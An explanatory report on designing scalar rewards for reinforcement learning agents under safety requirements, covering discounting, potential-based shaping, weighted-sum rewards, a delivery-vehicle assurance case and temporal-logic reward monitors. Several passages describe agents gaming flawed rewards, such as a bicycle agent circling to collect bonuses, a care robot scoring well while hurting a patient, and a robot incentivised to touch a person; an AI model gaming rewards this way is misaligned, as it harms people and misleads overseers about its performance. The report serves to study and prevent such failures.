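# Scalar reward design for reinforcement learning agents under safety requirements

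## What a reinforcement learning agent optimises

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error rather than from correct answers. After every action the agent receives a number, the reward, and a training algorithm changes its behaviour to increase the total reward. Engineers train controllers for robots, vehicles and industrial plant this way, and AI companies use the same method on language models. Reward design means choosing these rewards. Safety requirements make this harder because designers must account for forbidden behaviour either in the same reward as the task or through a separate mechanism.

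### States, actions and returns

A reinforcement learning agent might control a robot that carries parcels across a warehouse where people also work. The state at each step consists of the robot's position, speed and battery charge, and the positions of the nearest people. The agent takes an action, such as turning or changing speed. The environment, which includes the building, the people and the robot's own wheels, then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state, and it may involve chance. Researchers call this setup a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the current state contains all the information from the past that is relevant to what happens next. The usual symbols are s for state, a for action, r for reward and π for policy, which Bista (2026) also uses in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*.

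An episode is one run of the task. Termination is the event that ends it, such as the parcel reaching its shelf, the robot crashing or the battery dying. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), an overview of the field, describes the end of an episode as a state that leads only to itself and gives zero reward forever. Under any reward function, the agent is therefore in effect choosing between the rewards from continuing and the zero reward from stopping.

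The agent's aim is the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode. For an episode of T steps,

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T$$

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the robot receives −1 on each of two steps along the aisle and +10 on the third, when it delivers the parcel. With γ = 0.9 the return is −1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2. Without discounting (γ = 1) it is 8.

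Training aims to maximise the *expected* return, which is the average return over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. For a policy that usually completes its deliveries but occasionally hits someone, this average combines the rewards for deliveries with the penalties for collisions and gives collisions no special treatment.

A discount factor γ below 1 makes late reward worth less than early reward. It can be read as an assumption that the run will end at the next step with probability 1 − γ. Murphy gives figures for γ = 0.99: a final reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. This small difference can lead the agent to prefer a riskier route. If the only reward is 1 for success, a 15-step route that fails one time in a hundred is worth about 0.85, more than a 17-step route that never fails.

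*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains when discounting changes what the agent optimises. If all episodes last the same fixed number of steps and the reward comes at the end, discounting reduces the reward for every success by the same factor, so the policy with the highest return is the one most likely to succeed. If an episode can end early, discounting also favours succeeding sooner. Setting γ = 1 removes that preference, and the return stays finite because the episode ends.

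### What the designers want and what the agent receives

The specification, the true objective and the reward are different things, though people confuse them in conversation. The specification is the statement, in words or logic, of what the system must achieve and avoid. For example, a robot must deliver each parcel to its shelf and never touch a person. The true objective is what the designers want, including things that nobody wrote down, such as keeping the robot from parking in front of the fire exit. The reward is a function that somebody has to write or train, for example +10 for a delivery, −1 for each step and −50 for touching a person.

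The training algorithm receives only the output of that function. Nothing in the −50 indicates that it stands for an injury, and without discounting it counts the same as fifty wasted steps. Even when the state includes a written instruction, as it does for a language model, training pushes the policy towards whatever earned reward, whether or not that matches the instruction.

The designers may also base the reward on things the agent cannot observe. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a setting where a designer holds the preferences and a separate agent learns, and gives the designer their own stream of observations, possibly richer than the agent's. In the warehouse, a ceiling camera might register a contact that the robot's sensors missed. The robot would then receive a reward of −50 that nothing in its own state explains.

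Reinforcement learning uses a single reward number because training requires comparing policies, and the expected return ranks every pair. Separate scores for safety, timeliness and energy use, as in Bowling and colleagues' example of an autonomous taxi, leave two policies unranked whenever each scores better on a different measure. Researchers dispute whether one number can express every goal. Bowling and colleagues conclude that it can if and only if the designer's preferences obey five axioms, which some constrained problems violate.

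### Reward is relative

A reward of −50 means nothing by itself. Multiply every reward in the warehouse by ten, so that a delivery pays 100, a step −10 and a contact −500, and every return also grows tenfold. The order of the policies stays as it was. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which studies how far behaviour pins down the reward behind it, lists multiplication by a positive constant among the changes that preserve the set of optimal policies. So a designer who wants to make contact "more serious" has to raise its penalty relative to the other rewards. (The scale can still matter to a learning algorithm, which works with finite data and imperfect estimates, but it does not matter to which policy is best.)

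Adding a constant c to the reward at every step can change which policy is optimal. It raises the undiscounted return of an episode of T steps by cT. If every episode has the same length, all policies gain the same amount and their ranking does not change. If the agent's behaviour influences when the episode ends, a positive c rewards the agent for prolonging the episode and a negative c penalises it for doing so.

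Adding a constant to every reward also leaves the agent's choices unchanged in a discounted task that never ends. *Relative Value Learning* (2026) proves that adding (1 − γ)c to every reward raises the value of every state (the expected return from that state onwards) by exactly c. The agent's choices depend only on the differences in value between states and between actions, and these stay the same.

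Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that this result can fail in episodic tasks, where a constant shift can change the optimal policy. They note that an earlier analysis of such shifts left out the condition on terminal states. In their limiting case, every transition gives the same non-zero reward, so the agent can influence only the length of the episode. It learns to prolong the episode as much as possible if the reward is positive and to end it as quickly as possible if the reward is negative.

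Their formulas imply that the shift would be harmless again if the step that ends the episode added c/(1 − γ) instead of c. This is the discounted value of receiving c at every step forever. With c = 1 and γ = 0.9, it equals 10. Designers who add "a small reward for staying upright" rarely add this final reward, often because they want longer episodes.

The same fact appears in Bowling and colleagues' theorem. Multiplying a utility over whole histories by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, leaves the preferences it represents unchanged. The reward per step can only be multiplied by a positive number, because histories can differ in length, so adding a constant to every step can change which histories are preferred.

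### Shaping rewards

Some terms in a reward function help the agent learn but are not part of the goal. If the robot receives +10 on delivery and 0 at every other step, it may wander through thousands of early training episodes without earning any reward. A shaping reward provides intermediate feedback, for instance a small bonus for moving closer to the shelf.

Done carelessly, this changes the task. A bonus for each step towards the shelf, with no matching charge for each step away, pays the robot to go back and forth. The safe construction starts from a potential Φ(s), a guess at how good each state is, and adds

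$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over an episode the intermediate terms cancel, which leaves the potential of the last state, discounted, minus the potential of the first. If every terminal state has potential zero, only −Φ of the starting state remains, and that is the same for every policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the theorem that Ng and colleagues proved in 1999: shaping of this form preserves the set of optimal policies, and apart from rescaling the reward no other transition-based form does so without further assumptions about the environment. The 2026 paper also corrects a common gloss on the result. Individual steps around a loop may well earn positive shaping reward, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

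The guarantee covers the best policy but not how fast the agent finds it. Müller and Kudenko trained an agent on a 25-by-25 grid with the ideal potential, which is the true value of each state. The agent did not converge within 100,000 training steps when its initial estimates were all 1 or all −1. It converged quickly when they were all 0, though its performance took much longer to settle.

Shaping of this kind also cannot add a goal that the reward lacks. Müller and Kudenko note that the incentive to finish in a goal state has to come from the original reward. Prohibitions have to come from it too. If touching people does not affect the unshaped reward, no potential will make the optimal policy avoid it.

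### Penalty, cost and constraint

Suppose the robot brushes against a worker. The designers can record the contact in the reward as a penalty, the −50 above, which is then added to everything else in the sum. Or they can leave the reward alone and record the contact on a separate counter, called a cost, which goes up by 1 each time. A cost has no effect on which policies are allowed until somebody sets a limit on it, called a constraint. For example, the constraint might be that the expected number of contacts per episode must not exceed 0.001. A policy over the limit is then inadmissible however many parcels it delivers. A decision problem with one reward to maximise and one or more costs under limits is called a constrained Markov decision process.

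The meaning of "cost" varies between fields. Control engineers use it for whatever a controller minimises, including tracking error and effort. MathWorks' *Define Observation and Reward Signals in Custom Environments*, the documentation for a widely used engineering toolbox, uses the word this way and describes a function that gives the agent negative reward when it violates an existing controller's constraints. In this report's terms, the function turns the constraints into penalties, so they are no longer hard limits.

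### Goals happen, prohibitions do not

"Deliver the parcel" becomes true at a particular step, and the designers can pay for it at that step. "Do not touch anyone" has no such step. It holds when the episode begins, it goes on holding as long as nothing happens, and nobody can call it fulfilled until the episode is over. Most safety requirements have this shape. (Some do not. "Sound the horn before reversing" is an event, and a designer can reward it like any other.)

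There is no natural moment at which to reward compliance, and each substitute has a defect. The designers can penalise each contact, but a compliant episode then gets zero from the safety term, just as it would if the requirement did not exist. With no other source of information about the rule, the agent can learn it only by breaking it during training, which careful designers confine to simulation.

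Alternatively, designers can reward each step without a contact. In an episode of N steps with k contacts, a reward of 1 per clean step totals N − k, while a penalty of 1 per contact totals −k. The two totals differ by N, so they rank policies identically when N is fixed. When N varies, the per-step reward favours long episodes, and a robot that idles beside its charger may outscore one that delivers parcels. MathWorks recommends a small positive reward per step and a large penalty for failure for tasks that the agent must keep up for as long as possible, such as balancing a pole on a cart. In those tasks, avoiding failure is the same as doing the task, whereas in the warehouse, avoiding contacts conflicts with delivering parcels.

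Designers can also give a single reward at the end of an episode if no violation occurred. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* does this for requirements that cap the probability of an event, rewarding episodes in which the event did not occur. This matches the requirement closely, but a single number after several hundred steps gives little indication of which action prevented the event. If the designers discount the reward and let episodes end early, the agent collects more by ending sooner.

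A requirement that limits how often something may happen, such as "at most one contact in a thousand deliveries", is even harder to judge from a single step. It applies to the policy as a whole, so no single episode can satisfy or violate it, whether or not a contact occurs. The reward still has to assign each episode a number as it happens.

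## Writing a reward by hand from a list of requirements

Designers usually turn a list of requirements into a reward by measuring several outcomes, multiplying each measurement by a weight and adding the results. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes such weighted sums as typical for self-driving vehicles. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on driving agents and learned from the researchers behind eight of them how they had designed their rewards. In all eight cases, the researchers had started with a weighted sum and then changed the weights or terms by hand until they were satisfied with how the trained agent drove.

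### From a list to a sum

Designers first list the outcomes they want and those they want to avoid. For the reservoir with a hydroelectric plant in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021), the list might contain power output, floods and unmet demand for irrigation. An outcome missing from the list has no effect on the reward, so the agent will sacrifice it for the smallest gain elsewhere. Knox and colleagues note that a car rewarded for progress, with no term for its passengers' experience, may accelerate and brake harshly. If items on the list overlap, the reward counts the same harm twice, as when designers penalise both a collision and the cost of repairing the dented bumper.

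Next, the designers choose a measurement for each outcome. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, who worked on self-driving cars at nuTonomy, show how much depends on this choice in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Suppose the speed limit is 45 km/h. The crudest measure is 1 if the car ever exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise, which gives a car that is already speeding no reason to slow down. Measuring the time spent above the limit gives it a reason, but treats 50 km/h and 90 km/h alike. Multiplying that time by the largest excess accounts for the difference, so two seconds at 50 km/h count as 10 and two seconds at 90 km/h count as 90. For collisions with people, the researchers suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid hitting someone still brakes.

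The measurements then need a common scale. Breaking a traffic law may lead to a fine, hours in court or time in prison, and Knox and colleagues see no obvious way to convert one into another. They propose measuring everything in money. Governments already put a price even on small reductions in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per statistical life. But Knox and colleagues knew of nobody who had trained a driving agent on such a reward.

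In practice the weights have to do the converting. With measurements x and weights w, the reward at step t is

$$R_t = w_1 x_{1,t} + w_2 x_{2,t} + \dots + w_n x_{n,t}$$

where unwanted outcomes have negative weights. The ratio of two weights is an exchange rate: it determines how much of one outcome the agent should accept to avoid one unit of another.

Finally, the designers train an agent, watch it and revise the reward. Hayes and colleagues call this "a semi-blind manual process", in which the designers try a handful of weightings and stop at the first acceptable result, which may be far from the best one available. The designers also can't easily aim for a particular outcome, since doubling the weight on power does not double the power generated. Knox and colleagues add that weights tuned until one algorithm performs well in short training runs may suit that algorithm and those runs better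 than they suit the task. They accept a revision, however, if watching the agent has changed the designers' minds about what the task requires.

Language models now do much of the work of writing rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes the reward as program code and revises it after each round of training. In one round of a system called Eureka, the language model wrote eight rewards for a simulated robot that had to press a button. The agents trained on these rewards succeeded between 0% and 89% of the time, and Eureka kept the best reward for revision. Most rewards from these systems are still weighted sums, and the later rounds mainly adjust the weights.

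### A delivery vehicle with three requirements

In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) work through a small example from requirements to test results. They adapted AMLAS, a method for assembling the argument and evidence that a machine-learning component is safe, to reinforcement learning, and call the result AMLAS-RL. In their example, a simulated vehicle carries goods to a destination in an environment with one obstacle and eight unsafe zones, where something like radiation or magnetism might damage the goods. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per timestep.

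A hazard analysis supplied the reasons for the safety requirements. Entering an unsafe zone may do no immediate harm, but around 20 steps or more in total put the goods at substantial risk. A collision ends the mission, and the staff who retrieve a damaged vehicle are then at risk themselves. The requirements are:

- The vehicle reaches the goal before its energy runs out with probability at least 0.6.
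- It spends no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones.
- It collides with the obstacle with probability at most 0.1.

The development team rewarded the vehicle for getting closer to the goal and penalised the two violations. If D is the distance to the goal, the intended reward is

$$R_t = \beta\,(D_{t-1} - D_t) - 0.1 \times [\text{in an unsafe zone}] - 10 \times [\text{collision}]$$

where each bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and β scales the progress term. The training plan placed all objects at random in each episode. An episode ended at the goal, at a collision or after 500 steps.

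The developers then tested the vehicle in 1,000 trials. A separate verification team, whose plan the developers had not seen, ran 500 trials with random positions and another 250 in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. The verifiers also used 5,000 trials to estimate a simplified probabilistic model of the vehicle's behaviour, and calculated results from that model by model checking.

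| | Requirement | Internal tests | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle | Model checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missions that reached the goal | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | at most 20 on a mission | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Missions with a collision | at most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The developers concluded that the vehicle met its requirements, but near the obstacle it did not meet the first two. Imrie and colleagues advise revising the training and test plans.

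Both results on the first requirement were close to the threshold. The internal tests passed with 602 successes where 600 were needed, and the sampling error on 1,000 trials is about three percentage points either way. The test near the obstacle failed with 144 successes where 150 were needed. Time in unsafe zones rose by half, which looks more serious, but the paper gives no spread for that figure.

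### What the translation lost

The limits 0.6, 20 and 0.1 appear nowhere in the reward. (The 0.1 in the formula is the penalty for an unsafe step, not the collision limit.) A policy that exactly meets both safety limits collides on one mission in ten and spends 20 steps in unsafe zones on each mission. Its penalties average 0.1 × 10 + 20 × 0.1 = 3 per mission. A policy that never enters an unsafe zone but collides on three missions in ten also loses 3 per mission on average, even though its collision rate is three times the limit.

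The weights make one collision as bad as 100 unsafe steps, which is the full allowance for five missions. Imrie and colleagues give no argument for this ratio. It would be right if, say, each unsafe step did £10 of damage to the goods and a collision cost £1,000. But in their own hazard analysis the risk is substantial from around 20 steps, whereas the reward penalizes the first step as much as the twenty-first.

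The second requirement also applies to each mission separately, and a sum of penalties averaged over missions cannot capture a per-mission limit. Two missions with 16 unsafe steps each receive a total penalty of 3.2. A mission with no unsafe steps and a mission with 32 receive the same total, even though the mission with 32 exceeds the limit of 20. The tests had the same flaw because they compared the average with the limit. The average could be 15.94 even if up to three in four missions exceeded 20 steps. Counting the missions that exceeded the limit would have tested the requirement directly.

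A subtler problem with the progress reward is that the vehicle earns nothing extra for arriving. Without discounting, the progress terms over a mission add up to β times the distance gained, wherever the vehicle ends up. Knox and colleagues criticise a similar measure by comparing a car that always stops halfway with one that completes half its trips and never sets out on the others. Both cars make the same average progress, but Knox and colleagues would much rather commute in the second. For the York vehicle, always stopping 60% of the way earns as much as reaching the goal on 60% of equally long missions and staying put on the rest. Only the second policy meets the requirement, because the first never reaches the goal.

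The progress term is a shaping reward with potential −βD and no discounting. If the designers had set the potential to zero at the end of every episode, as the guarantee for shaping requires, this term would have given the vehicle no incentive to reach the goal.

The reward also omits energy, and the policy cannot observe how much remains because its only inputs are 48 range-sensor readings. Training episodes could last 500 steps, twice as long as the energy supply allows. A vehicle that arrived at step 400 in training would have collected its full progress reward, apart from any discounting, even though in use it would have run out of energy before arriving.

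The internal trials could end only at the goal, in a collision or with no energy left, so about 32% of them must have run out of energy. Successful missions finished with an average of 161 of the 250 units unspent, so the supply was ample for a vehicle that headed for the goal. On many missions, the vehicle seems to have got stuck or wandered. This reward does not penalize either behavior outside the unsafe zones, which may be why it happened. Too little training could also explain it, and the published figures do not distinguish between the two explanations.

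Designers tend to write a reward with particular training situations in mind, and *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that the same reward may lead to unwanted behaviour in new ones. The York trials near the obstacle are a mild example, since random placement could also put the vehicle there during training. But a rare starting position carries little weight in the expected return.

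### Errors in the printed formulas

Taken literally, two sets of formulas in the paper reverse the requirements. Imrie and colleagues define the reward as progress minus a cost, R = r − c, but print the cost as −0.1 in an unsafe zone and −10 for a collision. Subtracting these negative costs would give the vehicle a reward of 0.1 for every unsafe step and 10 for hitting the obstacle. The low collision rate suggests the software used the correct sign.

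The paper's model-checking formulas swap two labels. The paper uses m = 2 for a collision and m = 3 for reaching the goal, but the formulas require m = 2 with probability at least 0.6 and m = 3 with probability at most 0.1. As printed, they require the vehicle to collide on most missions and rarely reach the goal. The reported results, 60.4% arrivals and 5.8% collisions, satisfy the formulas once the labels are corrected.

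There are smaller slips as well. As worded, the third requirement asks for a probability of 0.1 of *not* colliding, and 7.56% of 1,000 trials would be 75.6 collisions, which isn't a whole number. These errors show how easily a sign or a label gets reversed between a requirement and a formula, even with only three requirements to translate, though they don't show that the experiment itself went wrong. A training algorithm would maximise the reversed reward just as it would the intended one.

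### When the list grows

*Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) cites a figure of more than 200 requirements for realistic driving, covering safety, traffic rules, comfort, law and ethics. If each of 200 requirements has its own weight, there are 19,900 pairs of requirements, and the ratio of the weights in each pair sets how the agent trades one off against the other. Nobody can consider every one of these trade-offs, yet the agent will act on all of them. Tuning the weights by experiment does not scale either, since testing every combination of just three values for five weights takes 243 training runs.

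Designers also face conflicting advice about how many terms to include. Knox and colleagues warn that the agent will be indifferent to any outcome the reward omits. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* recommends including only the necessary terms, because extra ones make tuning harder, send conflicting signals and obscure the main objective. Both are right, but a designer working from a specification with 200 entries can't follow both recommendations.

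A sum also values each outcome separately, whereas requirements often depend on one another, and better weights do not fix this. Berducci and Grosu give the example of a cart that balances a pole and has to pass under a hanging obstacle. Keeping the pole upright is comfortable, but here an upright pole hits the obstacle, so the cart has to let it tilt and then recover. The value of an upright pole therefore depends on where the cart is. Knox and colleagues give a simpler example, a trip that counts as a success only if the car arrives *and* does not crash. If each condition earns one point and the points are added, a car that never leaves its parking space scores the same as one that crashes and still arrives.

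Hayes and colleagues object that the engineer ends up making these decisions. For the reservoir, a government should decide how to balance floods against irrigation, but the engineer settles it in advance by picking weights and guessing at their effect. Summing the objectives also makes the result hard to question afterwards. Suppose a household robot breaks a vase. An agent with a single reward can report only that swerving would have lowered its expected return by 3.451. An agent with separate estimates for each objective might report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point, which the owner could then dispute.

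Some designers therefore avoid weights where they can. Censi and colleagues rank rules by priority, and others generate the reward from requirements written in formal logic.

### Testing against the requirements

Imrie and colleagues tell developers to assume that the reward reveals little about the agent's overall behavior. It can indicate whether training is progressing. But a return of 2.5 on the delivery task might come from a short, clean run or from a long run through unsafe zones, and only the first might satisfy the requirements. AMLAS-RL also allows a team to train several candidates on different rewards, in which case their returns are not comparable.

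The people who approve a system for use also have reason to check more than the reward. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) defines certification as a third party's written assurance that a product conforms to specified requirements. A high return is evidence of conformity only if somebody has shown that the reward and the requirements agree. In AMLAS-RL, the verifiers use the safety requirements to look for situations in which the agent fails. Their plan included starts near the obstacle, which exposed the problem that the developers' 1,000 random trials had missed.

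Berducci and Grosu needed an independent measure for a more practical reason: they were comparing agents trained on rewards with different scales. They scored each episode as

$$F = S + \tfrac{1}{2}T + \tfrac{1}{4}C$$

where S is 1 if the episode met every safety requirement and 0 otherwise, T does the same for reaching the target, and C is the average share of time for which the comfort requirements held. This is another weighted sum, but its weights stop comfort and success from compensating for a safety violation. Without S the score can't exceed 0.75, so any score of 1 or more means that the episode was safe. A score of 1.5 or more means that it also reached the target. No agent trained on F, which served only to monitor them.

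An independent test still has to measure the right thing, and the York average over missions did not. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports a more serious example from a simulated care robot that had to scratch a patient's itch. The robot scored well on the benchmark's task reward but poorly on a separate measure of the patient's preferences, and at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. When people watched videos of the care tasks and rated whether the robot had completed them, their ratings correlated only weakly with the benchmark's scores (0.36, against 0.78 for simple manipulation tasks). The force on an arm is hard to see in a video, so a test for this robot has to record that force.

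## Generating a reward from formally stated requirements

Designers can write the requirements as logical formulas and have a program compute the reward from them, instead of inventing a reward term for each requirement. A formula defines exactly which runs satisfy a requirement, but not how much that requirement matters, so designers still tend to need weights in some form.

### Requirements in temporal logic

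Temporal logic is a notation for statements about when things happen. Its building blocks, called atoms, are facts about a single step, such as "the robot is at the shelf". Designers combine them with "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬), and with operators for time:

- G ¬c, "always not c": c never happens.
- F b, "eventually b": b happens at least once.
- a U b, "a until b": b happens at some step, and a holds at every step before that.

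*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a version of this logic for finite runs, which suits episodes. The designer supplies a list of weighted formulas and a labelling function that determines which atoms hold in a given state. The program classifies a formula as a safety requirement if every "not" stands directly before an atom and the formula contains no "until". G ¬c qualifies, but F b does not, because "eventually b" is shorthand for "true until b".

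### One formula worked through

Suppose the warehouse robot must visit the pick-up point (a) and then the shelf (b), and must never touch a person (c). An example formula from Adalat and Belardinelli covers the first part:

$$\neg a \;\mathcal{U}\; (a \wedge F\,b)$$

In words, the robot reaches the pick-up point for the first time at some step, and at that step or later it is at the shelf. The program translates the formula into a monitor, a small machine that reads the atoms at each step, changes state accordingly and outputs a reward. The output is zero until the robot has satisfied the formula, and then it equals the formula's weight, here 10. The prohibition G ¬c adds one more state, with a fixed reward ζ that is zero or negative. (G ¬c has weight zero in this example, so that avoiding people earns nothing by itself.)

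| Monitor state | Event | Next state | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0: nothing collected | none, or a visit to the shelf | 0 | 0 |
| 0: nothing collected | robot reaches the pick-up point | 1 | 0 |
| 1: parcel collected | none | 1 | 0 |
| 1: parcel collected | robot reaches the shelf | 2: delivered, episode ends | 10 |
| 0 or 1 | robot touches a person | 3: violation | ζ |
| 3: violation | anything, including a delivery | 3 | ζ |

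A robot that goes to the shelf, then to the pick-up point, then back to the shelf receives rewards of 0, 0 and 10 on those three arrivals. If it touches somebody on the way back and ζ = −1, it receives −1 at that step and at every later step, including when it reaches the shelf.

The episode has to end on delivery here, because the monitor would otherwise stay in state 2 and output 10 at every step. Reward machines, which Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, attach the reward to the transition between two states instead, so the agent can receive the 10 just once per delivery.

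### Why the reward needs memory

The robot is in the same position on both visits to the shelf but earns 10 only on the second, so the reward cannot be a function of its current position alone. Without the monitor's state, the robot could not tell whether a visit would earn 10 or nothing. Designers therefore add that state to what the agent observes. Adalat and Belardinelli prove that a policy based only on this combined state can do as well as one that remembers the whole history.

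The same device would fix the reward for one of the delivery vehicle's requirements, the limit of 20 unsafe steps per mission. A monitor with 22 states, one for each count from 0 to 20 and one for "limit exceeded", can withhold the penalty until step 21. The vehicle would observe the count, so it could take a shortcut through a zone early on and stay out of the zones once it had used up its allowance. The limit on collisions, a probability of at most 0.1, is hard to handle this way because a monitor evaluates only one run at a time.

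### Graded satisfaction

A yes-or-no monitor for "eventually b" outputs nothing until b happens, which may be hundreds of steps into an episode. Adalat and Belardinelli replace true and false with numbers between 0 and 1. "Not" turns x into 1 − x, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the lowest value so far, and "eventually" takes the highest. The monitor stores these running values in registers.

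In an example with a cart that balances a pole, the atom "balanced" has the value (0.209 − |angle|)/0.209, or 0 if the tilt exceeds 0.209, and "always balanced" has a weight of 4. If the pole tilts by 0.02, then by 0.10, and then stands upright, the atom's values are 0.90, 0.52 and 1. The reward at each step is the weight times the lowest value so far. Those lowest values are 0.90, 0.52 and 0.52, so the rewards are 3.6, 2.1 and 2.1, whereas a yes-or-no monitor would output 4 each time. The graded monitor lowers the reward for a dangerous tilt before the pole falls. But straightening the pole can only prevent further loss, because the lowest value so far can't increase.

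Grading also requires more memory, because the reward now depends on the worst tilt so far, which cannot be determined from the current angle. The paper's definition of the combined state includes the monitor's state but not its registers, so an agent built strictly to that definition would lack the number that determines its reward.

Adalat and Belardinelli compared the monitors on 12 simulated tasks, using a completion score that the agent never saw, averaged over training. Graded monitors scored higher than yes-or-no monitors on 11 of them, with the largest gap on Acrobot, a swing-up task (95% against 5%). However, the hand-written rewards that came with the tasks scored higher than the graded monitors on nine of the 12. Two of those nine were among three small grid tasks that DeepMind designed to test safety, where the scores were 97% against 77% and 61% against 29%. Part of the difference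 may be because some hand-written rewards used information that the agent could not observe, which the researchers ruled out for their monitors. The scoring was also not independent of the monitors. For the cart, the completion score is the average of the two graded atoms that the monitor uses, yet the hand-written reward still scored higher, at 45% against 33%.

A graded reward again requires a common scale. Qian and Mitsch, in *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning*, start from a mathematical model of a vehicle and a machine-checked proof that the vehicle is safe as long as its controller stays within the model's limits. Their safety reward measures how far an action lies inside or outside those limits. They add it to the task reward only when the action is outside, since a bonus for staying well inside would make the vehicle overcautious. When several limits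 apply at once, the smallest margin sets the safety reward, even if one margin is in metres and another in metres per second. They acknowledge that the relative sizes of the safety and task rewards entirely determine which takes priority.

The proposed remedy lets designers rescale the margins, which takes as much care as choosing weights. The safety proof does not cover either of the following scaling functions. The first, intended as a strong penalty, cubes negative margins. A margin of −2 becomes −8, but −0.5 becomes −0.125, so small violations are penalized less than before. The second, meant to encourage driving close to a speed limit, replaces a positive margin with its reciprocal, which grows without bound as the vehicle approaches the limit.

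### What happens after a violation

Once the agent violates a safety formula, Adalat and Belardinelli hold the reward at ζ for the rest of the run, overriding the rewards from every other formula. In their example, a self-driving car that runs a red light could make up for an ordinary penalty by driving well afterwards. In the warehouse, where the reward is −50 for a contact and 10 for a delivery, five more deliveries offset one contact under an ordinary penalty, but later deliveries don't change the fixed reward.

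But the agent keeps whatever it earned before the violation. Suppose a robot has 20 parcels to deliver in one episode, at a reward of 10 each, and ζ = 0. If it hits someone before the first delivery, it loses 200, but if it does so just before the last, it loses only 10, although the injury may be just as bad. After that, hitting someone else doesn't reduce its reward, so it has no reason to be careful. Even before it has hit anyone, the robot still weighs possible loss against possible gain, so it will take a small enough risk if that saves enough time.

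Combining this rule with a hand-written reward can make a violation yield more reward than continuing the task. If designers also subtract 1 per step to discourage delay, a robot 30 steps from the shelf has an expected return of 10 − 30 = −20 if it continues. Touching someone would fix its reward at ζ = 0 and end the step penalty, so the robot has an incentive to do it. Monitors with positive weights avoid this problem because they never output a negative reward before a violation. A designer who adds the step penalty has to set ζ low enough to remove the incentive.

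### The circling bicycle

Monitors often give no reward for long stretches, and designers are tempted to add bonuses for progress. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

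Klassen (2016), in lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the mistake with a corridor of four positions and a goal beyond the last one. Each step gives a reward of −1, and the final step into the goal gives 100. Adding a bonus of 3 for each step along the corridor towards the goal raises the reward for a forward step to 2, while a backward step still gives −1. Each trip forward and back therefore gains 1, and the agent can still collect the 100 afterwards. Without discounting or a time limit, the agent maximises its total reward by moving back and forth forever instead of reaching the goal.

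Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to bonuses that do not derive from a potential. Their construction, introduced in the first section, adds F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each transition. In the corridor, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 add 3 for a step forward and subtract 3 for a step back. A trip forward and back still earns a total reward of −2, as it did without the bonus.

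Without discounting, the shaping rewards around any closed loop sum to zero. With discounting, a loop of n steps from s back to s adds γⁿΦ(s) − Φ(s), which may be positive. If Φ(s) = −10, γ = 0.9 and n = 4, the loop adds 3.4. The agent still gains nothing from the loop, because the total discounted shaping reward from s onwards is −Φ(s) = 10 with or without it. Taking the loop delays that 10 by four steps, which discounts it to 6.6, and the 3.4 from the loop makes up the difference.

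The proof that optimal policies do not change takes two lines. Let Q*(s, a) be the best expected return available after taking action a in state s. It equals the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the best action after that:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the expectation:

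$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,s') + F(s,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} \big(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\big]$$

This is the same equation for an agent with reward R + F, and its solution is Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Shaping subtracts the same amount, Φ(s), from the value of every action in s, so the best action doesn't change. Klassen adds that the identity holds for any policy, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

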